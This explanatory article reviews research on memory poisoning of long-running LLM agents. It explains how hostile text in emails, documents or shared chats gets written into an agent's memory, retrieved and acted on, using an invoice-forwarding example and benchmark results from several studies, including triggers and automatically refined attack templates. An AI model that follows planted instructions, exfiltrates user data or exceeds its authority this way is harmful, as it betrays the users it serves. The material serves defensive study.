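# Persistent memory and feedback loops in adaptive attacks on long-running LLM agents

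## What does a long-running agent keep between sessions, and who can change it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is an LLM that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are ordinary software such as an email client, a browser or a code runner. The model writes a request, for instance to open an email, and the program around it runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model then reads the result and chooses its next step. Researchers took a while to agree on what "agent" meant. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), some people in 2023 and 2024 called a model an agent once it could call a calculator, while others reserved the term for systems that also planned and remembered.

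At each step the model can use only what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The window holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, the tool results so far and the model's own earlier output. A session is one task or conversation, and it starts with a fresh context window. Many projects are too long for one session. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes a blog post in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said the core challenge of long-running agents is that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Developers get around this by letting the agent keep notes outside the context window and read them back later. The notes also give outsiders a target, because anyone who can influence them can influence work the agent has not yet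 begun.

### Prompt injection and the invoice assistant

The basic weakness, prompt injection, is older than agent memory. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model obeys. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness, because a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and lacks the strict separation between commands and data that a database can enforce.

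The CV is an example of *indirect* prompt injection. In *direct* injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile instruction into the conversation. When people talk about agents, "prompt injection" alone usually means the indirect kind, because agents read so much text written by strangers.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, gives the example of an assistant that handles a firm's invoices. The assistant reads an email from a stranger who falsely states that the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the assistant has no memory and acts on the email, the firm leaks one invoice. If it has a memory, it may save the false statement as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window. This is memory poisoning, in which an attacker causes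 an agent to store false or hostile information that affects later sessions.

### What the agent keeps

Short-term memory is whatever the context window holds during a session, and it disappears when the session ends. Long-term memory is what the system stores outside the context window and brings back in later sessions. Hu and colleagues point out that the same store can serve both purposes, depending on when the agent writes to it and reads from it. A bigger context window doesn't remove the need for long-term memory. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger window improves recall within a session, but nothing in it automatically carries over to the next one.

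Compaction sits between short-term and long-term memory. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the system replaces the history with a summary so that work can continue. The summary is short-term memory if it stays in the session, but many agents also save all or part of it, and what they save becomes long-term memory.

Surveys often classify long-term memory using terms from psychology. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) divides it into episodic memory (what happened), semantic memory (what is known) and procedural memory (how to act). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same division but calls the types experience, factual and procedural memory. For the invoice assistant, the address that should receive copies is a fact, a record that last month's invoices went there without complaint is an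 experience, and a saved routine for sending invoices that includes the forwarding step is a procedure. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most dangerous of the three for an attacker to reach, because the agent executes them directly rather than just taking them into account.

The stores themselves vary a good deal:

- **Extracted facts.** A model reads the finished session and writes short statements about it. The system turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and later fetches the statements closest to the current request. Mem0 is a widely studied example.
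- **Linked notes.** In A-MEM, as *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the agent writes a description for each memory, links it to related experiences and revises its content as new information arrives.
- **Knowledge graphs.** Systems such as Graphiti store entities (a client, a mailbox) and the relations between them.
- **Memory files.** These are plain text documents. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, people write one set of files and the model writes another for itself. At the start of every conversation the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever limit comes first, of the model's index file, and the model opens the detailed notes when it needs them. The open-source agent Hermes has two short files, capped at 2,200 and 1,375 characters, which Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes as entering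 the system prompt as a frozen snapshot when a session begins.
- **Skills.** A skill is a saved procedure that the agent loads when a matching task comes up. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* presents these as the way in which Hermes learns from experience. An agent that turns its past runs into reusable rules, skills or examples, without anyone retraining the model, is a self-evolving agent.

A real product usually combines several of these, and some of what persists isn't called "memory". *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also counts workspace files, databases and the saved state of connected applications, any of which an agent can write to in one session and read in another.

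### Retrieve, interact, write

Yang and colleagues reduce all these designs to a cycle with two equations. Number the sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before session $t$ the system retrieves:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's request in session $t$, and $M_{t-1}$ is everything in the long-term store when the previous session ended. The retrieval method, $\rho$ (rho), can be any method, such as a similarity search, a walk through a graph, or loading a full file. The system places the retrieved content, $c_t$, in the context window with the request.

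Then the agent works. The record of the session is $\tau_t$ (tau), which contains the request $x_t$, each action the agent took, each observation a tool returned, and the final reply. When the session ends, the system writes:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

The update $U$ takes the old store and the session record and produces the new store. It may extract, summarise, merge, link or delete content. The store begins empty, so $M_0 = \emptyset$.

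In the invoice case, the stranger controls part of one observation, the text returned when the assistant opened the email in session $t_0$. Observations belong to $\tau_{t_0}$, so $U$ receives the stranger's words as input even though the stranger has no access to the store. Suppose $U$ turns them into an entry that lists forwarding invoices as a user preference. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to bill a client. That request is the new $x_t$, and $\rho$ selects the entry as relevant. The context $c_t$ now contains the false preference and the genuine request, but not the email.

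The attack succeeds only if $U$ keeps the statement in some usable form, later updates do not remove it, $\rho$ returns it, and the model acts on it. Systems differ greatly in how often each of these happens.

As a simplification, the equations put retrieval before the session and writing after it. But Claude Code reads and writes its memory files during a session, and other agents search their memory several times during a task. In such systems, what the agent recalls still depends on earlier writes, and what it writes still depends on what it has read.

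### Four write channels

A write channel is a route by which information enters long-term memory. Dash and colleagues distinguish four, based on what triggers the write and what determines the entry's content.

The simplest way to change an agent's memory is an *explicit write*, in which someone tells the agent to save something and it does. Users often do this, for example when they ask a coding agent to remember which package manager they prefer. Explicit writes become a problem when the instruction to save comes from a web page or an email and the agent treats it as the user's own.

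A *system-prompt-driven write* needs no such instruction. The developer gives the agent a standing policy, often a vague one such as saving relevant information, and the model checks incoming content against it. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes an ordinary, harmless example. Whenever a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's interface adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to record its status, progress and thoughts as it works. Under a policy like that, the invoice assistant may save a stranger's matter-of-fact sentence about where the firm's invoices go, even if the stranger never asks it to remember anything.

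In a *compaction-driven write*, a system event, such as a full context window or the end of a session, triggers a summarising model to decide what to keep. Dash and colleagues note that the prompts for this step typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. The model might therefore reduce a long email thread to a few lines, including one about forwarding invoices, without recording whose email it came from.

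The fourth channel is the *experience-to-procedure write*. After finishing a task, recovering from an error or receiving a correction, the agent saves its method as a skill if it judges the method reusable. If the assistant forwarded an invoice during the task because of the stranger's email, the saved skill can include forwarding as a step.

Only the explicit write is direct, meaning that an instruction determines the content. In the other channels, the model infers what to store. The channels differ in what triggers the write, so a user who asks the agent to turn a finished job into a skill is using the explicit channel, even though the result is a procedure.

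The list covers only what a single agent writes to its own memory. Lin and colleagues add sharing between agents, where one agent's entry becomes another's. People can also edit memory files directly. A project's instruction file for Claude Code is shared with the code through version control, so a colleague can change what the agent reads at the start of a session. Claude Code asks for approval the first time such a file imports another from outside the project, which Anthropic explains as protection against files that other people commit.

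All these routes tend to lack provenance, a record of where a piece of information came from and who vouched for it. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking provenance in current systems. Without one, a preference the user stated can look identical in the store to one a stranger invented.

### Three positions for an attacker

Papers on memory poisoning assume quite different attackers, which makes their results hard to compare. Most of the assumptions fit one of these positions.

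| Position | Can write | Can observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious user | The requests $x_t$, and through them the session record | The agent's replies, including refusals and visible errors |
| Author of content the agent reads | Part of a tool result, such as a web page, document or email | Nothing inside the session; only effects that reach the outside |
| Participant in a shared store | Messages or tasks that feed a memory which other people's sessions also use | Replies to their own requests, which may draw on the common store |

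A malicious user can observe the agent more closely than other attackers can. If every user's memory is separate, false information planted by this user misleads the agent only in that user's own sessions, but the user can still target the operator's rules or other people's data. Lin and colleagues describe an attack called ADAM, which uses the agent's replies to estimate what its private memory contains and adapts the next query to that estimate.

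The stranger in the invoice example is the author of content. According to Dash and colleagues, an attacker in this position cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt, pose as the user or watch the agent's reasoning, and doesn't know which model is running. The attacker can only put text where the agent will read it and use whatever the agent's public documentation reveals. Xie and colleagues add that the attacker need not know what the user will later ask. The attacker can sometimes see the result, however. If a forwarded invoice arrives in the stranger's mailbox, the stranger knows that the attack worked. If none arrives, that is weaker evidence that it failed.

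Shared memory stores are common in workplaces. *MemPoison* (2026) gives the example of assistants on Slack or Discord that keep extracting facts from a group's conversation into one memory, where a message from any member, or from a hijacked member account, can affect the answers everyone else gets. Medical assistants that summarise consultations into records for several care providers are similar. *SMSR* (2026) notes more generally that attackers get in through the same write path that lets the agent accumulate useful context. In our invoice firm, a contractor with access to the accounts channel could mention the forwarding address there, then check whether the assistant uses it by asking where invoices go.

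Dash and colleagues exclude malicious users and shared stores from their study, treating them as stronger threats, whereas Xie and colleagues allow hostile user input. Some earlier work gives the attacker more access than any row of the table does by letting them write entries directly to memory, which in practice would require a break-in or an insider.

### Two loops

An attacker who observes the result of one attempt and changes the next is running an *attacker-side loop*. Write $p_1$ for the first hostile text and $y_1$ for whatever the attacker learns from it, such as a reply, an error message, or whether an invoice arrives. The attacker chooses $p_2$ based on $p_1$ and $y_1$, then $p_3$ based on everything so far. Someone who changes the attack in response to the target or its defence is an adaptive attacker. David C expects prompt injection attackers in general to adapt. He advises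 operators to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures may reveal it at an early stage.

In the *agent-side loop*, the agent's outputs and experiences go into the memory store and shape its later behaviour, which produces new outputs and experiences. In the notation above, $M_{t-1}$ affects $c_t$, which affects what the agent does in $\tau_t$, which affects $M_t$. Suppose the assistant recalls the false preference and forwards an invoice to the stranger's address. The session record now shows this as part of normal business, and the update may save it as a new memory. If it does, one email has produced two entries, the second of which describes something that really happened.

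Each loop can run without the other. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the attacker's text enters a single tool result once and the attacker does nothing more, so any effect on the ordinary tasks that follow comes from the agent's own store. Conversely, an assistant whose memory is empty after every session ($M_t = \emptyset$) keeps nothing from a hostile email, but the sender remembers the attempt and can send a better one the next day. Erasing the agent's memory therefore breaks the agent-side loop without removing what the attacker has learned, while blocking a sender after the first email stops that sender's next attempt but leaves any stored preference in place.

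The agent-side loop can occur without an attacker. Lin and colleagues report simulations in which agents repeated personal details from a user's profile, the simulated users answered in kind, and their answers strengthened the profile.

An attacker can combine the loops. Yang and colleagues also tested texts that an LLM had refined over several rounds of trial runs in a separate practice environment, using feedback on what the practice agent stored and did. The LLM finished refining the text before the real target saw anything, and the attacker then needed to insert it only once.

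Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of bounded series of attempts, in which the attacker achieves the goal. A one-shot test scores a single attempt, or a fixed set of attempts, within one session. For an attacker who returns, researchers can report ASR@k, the share of targets compromised at least once within $k$ attempts. Yang and colleagues measure the lasting effect of a planted memory by behavioural reach, the share of runs in which the memory produces the attacker's goal in at least one later session. Papers also define success differently. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the hostile instruction is in the store, whether or not the agent ever acts on it, while Yang and colleagues reserve ASR for what the agent does in the session where it first reads the text. If the assistant saves the stranger's address today but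 doesn't forward an invoice to it until next month, the attack succeeds under Dash and colleagues' definition and fails under Yang and colleagues'.

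## How does hostile text become a memory that the agent later acts on?

The two definitions disagree because they measure different points of one process, in which hostile text is written to memory, retrieved for a later task and acted on. The probability that an attack gets through all three stages is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{write and retrieve})$$

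where the vertical bar means "given". Retrieval counts only attacks that produced a write, and action counts only those that also led to retrieval. An attack with an 80% chance at every stage therefore succeeds about 51% of the time. A headline rate means little until the reader knows which stage it describes.

### What can stop the attack at each stage

In the invoice example, the write stage begins when the assistant opens the stranger's email. The model may detect that the claim about forwarding comes from someone other than its user and refuse to save it, or it may answer the user's question about the email and save nothing. If a separate program manages the memory, that program may discard the sentence as unimportant. It may instead save something harmless, such as a note that an email about invoices arrived, without the address or the false preference.

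Some memory programs never read the email. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested a setup modelled on Mem0, in which the program receives only the user's request and the assistant's reply. The false preference can reach the memory only if the assistant repeats it in its reply.

Retrieval happens three weeks later, when the user asks the assistant to bill a client. A similarity search ranks the entry against every other memory, and an entry about forwarding invoices should rank high for a billing request and low for a restaurant booking. An attacker who can guess the user's likely requests can word the false preference to resemble them. If an agent instead loads its whole memory into every session, it loads the false preference whatever the user asks.

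Ordinary prompt injections often fail to influence an agent's later tasks, even when the agent stores them. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) took attack text from AgentDojo, a benchmark for single-session prompt injection, and sent it to agents with long-term memory. The agents stored it about as often as text written for memory poisoning, but it achieved the attacker's goal in later tasks only 0–16.7% of the time. They explain that the agents rarely retrieved the text because it wasn't written to match later requests.

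At the action stage, the model has both the user's request and the false preference in its context window. It can ignore the preference, question it or refuse. But forwarding a copy doesn't conflict with billing the client, so the assistant can do what the user asked and what the stranger wanted in the same session. Pulipaka and colleagues call this contextual assimilation and consider it the main reason models act on planted memories. The entry looks like a preference or a workflow rule, which a helpful assistant would normally follow.

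### Earlier attacks needed more access

According to *MemPoison*, AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) skipped the write stage by assuming that the attacker could write entries directly to the agent's database. The attacker then searched for a *trigger*, a short string of words that makes the system retrieve the planted entry whenever a request contains it.

MINJA, by Dong and colleagues (2025), does not need access to the database. The attacker only sends queries, as any user might, and leads the agent to save a faulty chain of reasoning. According to *MemPoison*, a remaining weakness is that the attacker must write separate text for each question they want the agent to get wrong. Torres and colleagues call the whole setting impractical because the attacker would need the user's credentials. That objection applies to a private assistant but not to a shared memory store.

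Later papers dropped more of these assumptions. Dash and colleagues, Pulipaka and colleagues, and Torres and colleagues all confine the attacker to content the agent reads, such as a document or an email. Pulipaka and colleagues also avoid the need for new text each time by using one template that an attacker can combine with any false memory and insert into many documents. In the *MemPoison* experiments, the attacker still converses with the agent, but the system does not store the conversation word for word.

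### Write, retrieval and action rates in six models

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 test cases, each pairing a document with an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, code and financial transcripts. In 500 cases, the goal was to influence the assistant's conversations, such as by making it favour a brand or believe something false about its user. In the other 200, the goal was to make an agent act through its tools, such as by sending files to an outside address. The user asked a normal question about the document, which contained a hostile passage. A memory write counted only if a separate LLM judged that the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning.

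The table gives the results in percent. The write rates come from tests in which the model used its own memory tool. The last two columns cover action goals only, and only later tasks on a subject related to the planted memory.

| Model | Write rate, conversation goals | Write rate, action goals | Action rate after retrieval | End-to-end rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 83 | 63 |
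| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 79 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 60 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 89 | 60 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 82 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 80 | not given |

The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the attack text. With a simpler text from earlier work, a fake user review added to the document, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in only 4.2% of conversation cases, while DeepSeek V4-Pro stored it in 79.0%. A test using only the fake review would have made GPT-5.5 look nearly immune. The template that reached 99.8% came from an automated search in which one LLM proposed texts and another criticised the failures.

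The write rate also depends on the surrounding software. When a separate program managed the memory, GPT-5.5's write rate fell to 75.0% for conversation goals and 46.5% for action goals. Those figures may still be high for this arrangement, because Pulipaka and colleagues ran the main tests with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the memory manager, which was the most permissive of five managers in a smaller comparison. Across all six assistants, Flash-Lite saved the false memory in 63.8% of cases, compared with 24.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

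Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, and it differed from the other models in how it responded when it saved nothing. In the action tests, it openly refused in 61% of these cases, often telling the user that the document contained a hidden instruction. GPT-5.5 ignored the passage in 97.5% of such cases. Both responses keep the entry out of memory, but a user who gets no warning may later give the same document to another assistant.

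For the later stages, the researchers sampled 400 goals and put the planted memories in the store themselves. Without this step, they would have had very few cases to study from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced only 15 successful writes for action goals. They then opened a new session without the document. Half of the later tasks concerned the same subject as the planted memory.

Whether the task was related to the planted memory had more effect than the choice of model. When a separate model picked the memories to load, it picked the planted entry 90–98% of the time for related tasks and 3–18% of the time for unrelated ones. For unrelated tasks, a similarity search that returned the top five of 40–60 memories almost never fetched planted conversation memories, but it fetched planted action memories 98–99% of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues think it fetched action memories so often because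 all requests to an agent somewhat resemble operational instructions.

Once the planted memory was in the context window, agents carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 60–89% of related tasks and 6–17% of unrelated ones. The rate over all 1,200 agent runs was 45.5%. The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* gives the 60–89% range as a share of successful injections, but the full paper's figures are shares of successful retrievals and cover only related tasks.

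The invoice attack belongs to the paper's category of data exfiltration and privacy compromise. With GPT-5.5 and a separate memory manager, such goals led to a memory write in only 7.8% of cases, averaged over both attack texts, compared with 35.0% for operational sabotage. Once these goals were in the context window, however, all six models acted on them more often than on goals from any other category, at rates from 44.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably because sending a file somewhere is hard to tell apart from normal office work.

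The end-to-end rates are lower because they include attacks in which the write or retrieval failed. With GPT-5.4, 81 of 100 attacks with an action goal and a related later task produced a write. The system retrieved 73 of those memories, and the agent acted on 63. The 81% write rate is lower than the 97% that GPT-5.4 had over all 200 action goals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the memories that the researchers planted for it, but only 3 of 100 complete attacks succeeded because only 3 produced a write.

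For conversation goals, the end-to-end rates on related tasks ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%. On unrelated tasks, when a model selected the memories, the rates were at most 1% for conversation goals and 5% for action goals. When a similarity search selected them instead, the estimated rate for action goals on unrelated tasks rose to as much as 27.5%, because the search kept returning the planted entry.

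Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public web versions of these products. The false memory got into ChatGPT in 24 of 25 cases, Claude in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded in the laboratory, which is why the result for Claude looks inconsistent with the table. The check shows that successful attacks carry over to the real products, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

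### Six kinds of hostile text

All of the attacks above use hidden instructions to try to make the agent save something. MPBench, the benchmark Dash and colleagues built, also covers text that contains no instruction. It has 3,240 test cases in seven settings, including email, web browsing and Slack. Dash and colleagues ran the cases on Hermes and OpenClaw, another open-source agent, using the model GPT-OSS-120B for both.

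In the table, "write" is the percentage of cases in which the hostile content entered memory, and "influence" is the percentage of those writes that affected a related task in a later session.

| Attack class | What the text does | OpenClaw: write / influence | Hermes: write / influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to remember something, or states a user preference | 18.25 / 44.23 | 42.67 / 86.33 |
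| Conditional command | Asks for the save once the user gives a common reply of agreement | 67.89 / 13.79 | 76.00 / 92.76 |
| Salience-driven compaction | Repeats a claim so that a summary will keep it | 45.10 / 11.31 | 85.17 / 69.86 |
| Policy-conformant fact | Presents a falsehood as useful information | 8.33 / 5.93 | 64.50 / 42.12 |
| False precedent | Describes a past success that never happened | 31.67 / 11.72 | 73.33 / 35.45 |
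| Skill procedure | Gets a hostile step into a procedure that the agent saves | not applicable | 58.33 / 61.67 |

The paper's average attack success rate of 50.46% counts only writes to memory. It averages the write rates of two agents, 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes. Once written, a memory influences the agent 41.05% of the time on average. Multiplying the write and influence rates for each class and then averaging gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, so the combined average describes neither agent well. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search.

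A high write rate also doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on what it stores. OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones but, once they were stored, followed them less than a third as often. Overall, it stored and later followed about 9% of conditional commands and 8% of explicit ones.

Dash and colleagues would class the invoice email as an explicit command if the stranger writes that the user prefers to forward invoices, and as a policy-conformant fact if the stranger writes that copies of the firm's invoices go to a certain address. Going by the class averages, the command would succeed from start to finish about 37% of the time on Hermes and 8% on OpenClaw, and the fact about 27% and 0.5%. Dropping the instruction therefore lowers the attacker's success rate, though not by much on a permissive agent like Hermes, and leaves a filter with far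 less to detect.

These results come from one model, and the tests simplify how hostile text reaches it. For email, Slack and web pages, Dash and colleagues placed the text next to the user's request in a block marked as untrusted external data. A real agent would fetch the text with a tool, perhaps without such a label, so the agents in the benchmark may have been more careful than they would be in real use.

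### Agents that read email and calendars

The attack closest to the invoice example is GhostWriter, by Torres and colleagues, which uses only emails and calendar invitations. In one scenario, an email falsely announces that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

Researchers tested five memory systems (Letta, MemoryOS, A-Mem, ExpeL and Mem0), each with four models. The models were Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Every agent first processed a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, so the hostile message had to compete with genuine memories. The researchers ran each of 16 attack scenarios five times. On average, the attack text reached memory about 98% of the time, and the agent later acted on it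 in about 60% of cases.

The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because agents of this kind save nearly everything they process, including hostile emails. The only systems below 100% were Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform a message before saving it. By contrast, in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the template had to get the model to make a memory write that it would not otherwise have made. That difference probably explains much of the gap between 98% here and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on action goals.

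Retrieval averaged about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the other two models, it was lower for Mem0 and ExpeL, falling to 57% in one case, because those models rewrote the messages less accurately and the rewritten text no longer matched the later request. A poor summary can therefore protect the user by accident, as can a weak model. MemoryOS with Llama 3.1 8B acted on the planted memory only 42% of the time, largely because it kept asking for more information or calling the wrong tool, which would have disrupted legitimate requests too.

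ExpeL had the lowest action rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores records of how past tasks went, and Torres and colleagues think models treat such records more as examples than as facts. Torres and colleagues also compared emails that give orders with emails that politely make false claims. The polite emails were much less effective when the goal was to make the agent exceed its authority, for instance by sending mail without the user's review, because agents could read them as optional advice.

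The 60% is probably higher than a real attacker would get from one email, because of two features of the design. Torres and colleagues describe activation as a rate measured after retrieval, so it appears to leave out entries that the system never retrieved. They also chose the later request to fit the planted memory, and made it once. A real user might not make a matching request for months, or at all.

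### Stores that keep only selected facts

*MemPoison* tests whether it is harder to plant hostile text in a memory store that saves selectively than in one that saves everything. It uses A-Mem, Mem0 and LangMem, the memory component of the LangChain programming framework. All three use an LLM to extract and rewrite what seems worth keeping. A personal, a medical and a financial agent each started with 2,000 genuine memories, and the attacker then tried to plant one hostile entry in a single turn of conversation. Test questions contained the attacker's trigger, and the attack succeeded if the agent's answer followed the planted content.

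The ranges below are success rates in percent across the three agents. The "plain store" keeps text exactly as it arrives.

| Attack | Plain store | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentPoison | 43–72 | 6–31 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| MINJA | 6–45 | 11–26 | 1–3 | 3–14 |
| *MemPoison* | 92–99 | 89–90 | 77–83 | 91–95 |

Selection nearly eliminates the older attacks on LangMem and Mem0. AgentPoison fails because its trigger is a string unrelated in meaning to the hostile content. The extracting model may drop the string as noise, save it as a separate entry, or rephrase it so that it no longer matches a later question. MINJA fails when extraction breaks its chain of reasoning into pieces. The comparison is a little unfair to AgentPoison, because it relied on direct database access and the researchers had to adapt it to work through conversation.

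The new attack links the trigger and the hostile content in one coherent statement, so the extracting model tends to keep them together. The trigger also resembles a name, because models usually copy names unchanged when they summarise. The attacker chooses it so that texts containing it have embeddings close to each other and far from those of ordinary memories. On Mem0, removing the linking statement reduced the success rate to zero for all three agents.

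Even as the number of genuine memories grew from 1,000 to 7,000, the system still retrieved the single hostile entry first for more than 95% of questions containing the trigger.

In a control experiment, the researchers planted the hostile content as a plain statement with no trigger, and all three selective memory systems saved it 87–100% of the time. These systems select for information that looks useful, and a false statement can look as useful as a true one. The selection does, however, damage the link between a stored falsehood and an arbitrary trigger.

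The invoice attack doesn't need such a link, since the false preference and a billing request are already about the same subject. An attack with a trigger needs the link, and also needs the trigger to appear in a later request. The attacker might put the trigger in a document that the user will ask the agent to summarise, or type it into an assistant that a whole team shares. The 77–95% success rates were measured on questions that already contained the trigger, so they don't show how often it would appear in practice. The advantage for the attacker is that the entry stays out of sight during normal use. The agents answered ordinary questions about as accurately as before, so users would have little reason to look for it.

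### Ten later sessions: an illustrative calculation

Pulipaka and colleagues, Dash and colleagues, and Torres and colleagues each follow a planted memory into one later session or request. A real memory may be available in hundreds. To see how much this could matter, take some made-up but plausible numbers. Suppose a write succeeds with probability 0.95, and each later session on a relevant subject independently triggers the attacker's action with probability 0.35. The chance of at least one trigger in $n$ such sessions is

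$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.65^n)$$

because $0.65^n$ is the chance that all $n$ sessions pass without incident. This gives 33% after one session, 69% after three and 94% after ten. It can never exceed 95%, since a memory that the agent didn't write can't be triggered. On these assumptions, a modest rate per session becomes near certainty in a couple of weeks of work.

The assumption that sessions are independent is weak, because the same entry comes back with the same wording every time, and some entries work much better than others. Suppose that 35% of planted memories trigger the action in every relevant session and the other 65% never do. The average rate per session is still 0.35, but the chance of at least one trigger is now $0.95 \times 0.35$, or 33%, however many sessions follow. If instead half of the memories have a rate of 0.60 and half a rate of 0.10, the chance is 78% after ten sessions.

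Variation between memories always pulls the answer in this direction. If each memory has its own trigger rate $p$, the chance of at least one trigger is

$$0.95 \times \left(1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over memories. The function $(1-p)^n$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average $p$. The 94% is therefore an upper limit for memories that differ in strength but have an average rate of 0.35.

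There is good evidence that the rates differ. In agent tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, planted memories led to the attacker's action in 90% of server administration runs and 9% of social media runs. A user tends to give an assistant the same kind of work week after week, so a memory that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. The memory store also changes over time, since a new entry can replace the false preference, or the user may correct it before it does any harm.

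Other kinds of dependence change how many invoices leak but not the chance that the first one does. Through the agent-side loop, forwarding one invoice can make the agent more likely to forward the next. If the user notices the stranger's address in the sent folder and deletes the memory entry, the leak stops, but one invoice has already gone out.

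## What decides how long a planted memory lasts and how far it spreads?

The ten-session calculation used invented rates, but Yang and colleagues measured real ones with their benchmark, MemoryDojo. They placed one hostile text where an agent would encounter it, ran the agent through sequences of up to 60 sessions, and recorded what its memory returned and what the agent did each time.

### One hostile text, then ordinary work

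MemoryDojo has 155 task sequences, called trajectories, built from 97 AgentDojo tasks in four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task is one session, but the mailbox, bank account and long-term memory carry over to the next. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one domain. Another 31 mix the four domains, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations.

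The hostile text appears once, at the end of a tool result in the first session. The attacker has one fixed goal in each domain, such as getting the agent to send a particular email, transfer $10 to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel. The researchers can check for these actions in every later session. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora.

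The *insertion rate* is the share of runs in which the memory contains the hostile text after the first session. The *retrieval rate* is the share of all later sessions in which the system returns an entry containing it. For both rates, an LLM judge checks for the text and counts a rewritten version or a fragment as a match.

Behavioural reach, as before, counts affected runs. *Task-level reach* is the share of all later sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the goal in session $t$ of run $j$, and 0 otherwise. If run $j$ has $T_j$ sessions and the hostile text arrives in session $t_{0,j}$, then over $N$ runs

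$$\text{behavioural reach} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[\sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t} \ge 1\right], \qquad \text{task-level reach} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t>t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - t_{0,j})}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two assistants each work for ten more sessions. If one forwards an invoice in all ten and the other never does, both measures are 50%. If each forwards one invoice, behavioural reach is 100% and task-level reach is 10%.

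### Results for five memory systems

The table gives the results, in percent, for single-domain trajectories and hostile texts that nobody had tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Insertion rate | Retrieval rate | Action rate after retrieval | Task-level reach | Behavioural reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
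| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 14.5 |

Task-level reach is the retrieval rate multiplied by the share of retrievals the agent acts on. In the four systems other than Mem0, that share was about 23%, so their task-level reach differs almost entirely because of retrieval rate.

A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original text, so the hostile instruction stays close to its first wording. Memora extracts short facts but links them to the full session record, and a search can return both. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, a harmless fact matched the user's request, and the search returned the hostile session record with it. Graphiti also keeps the full record, but its searches return brief statements about how entities are related. In one banking run, its store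 contained the hostile text word for word, but the returned statements omitted it.

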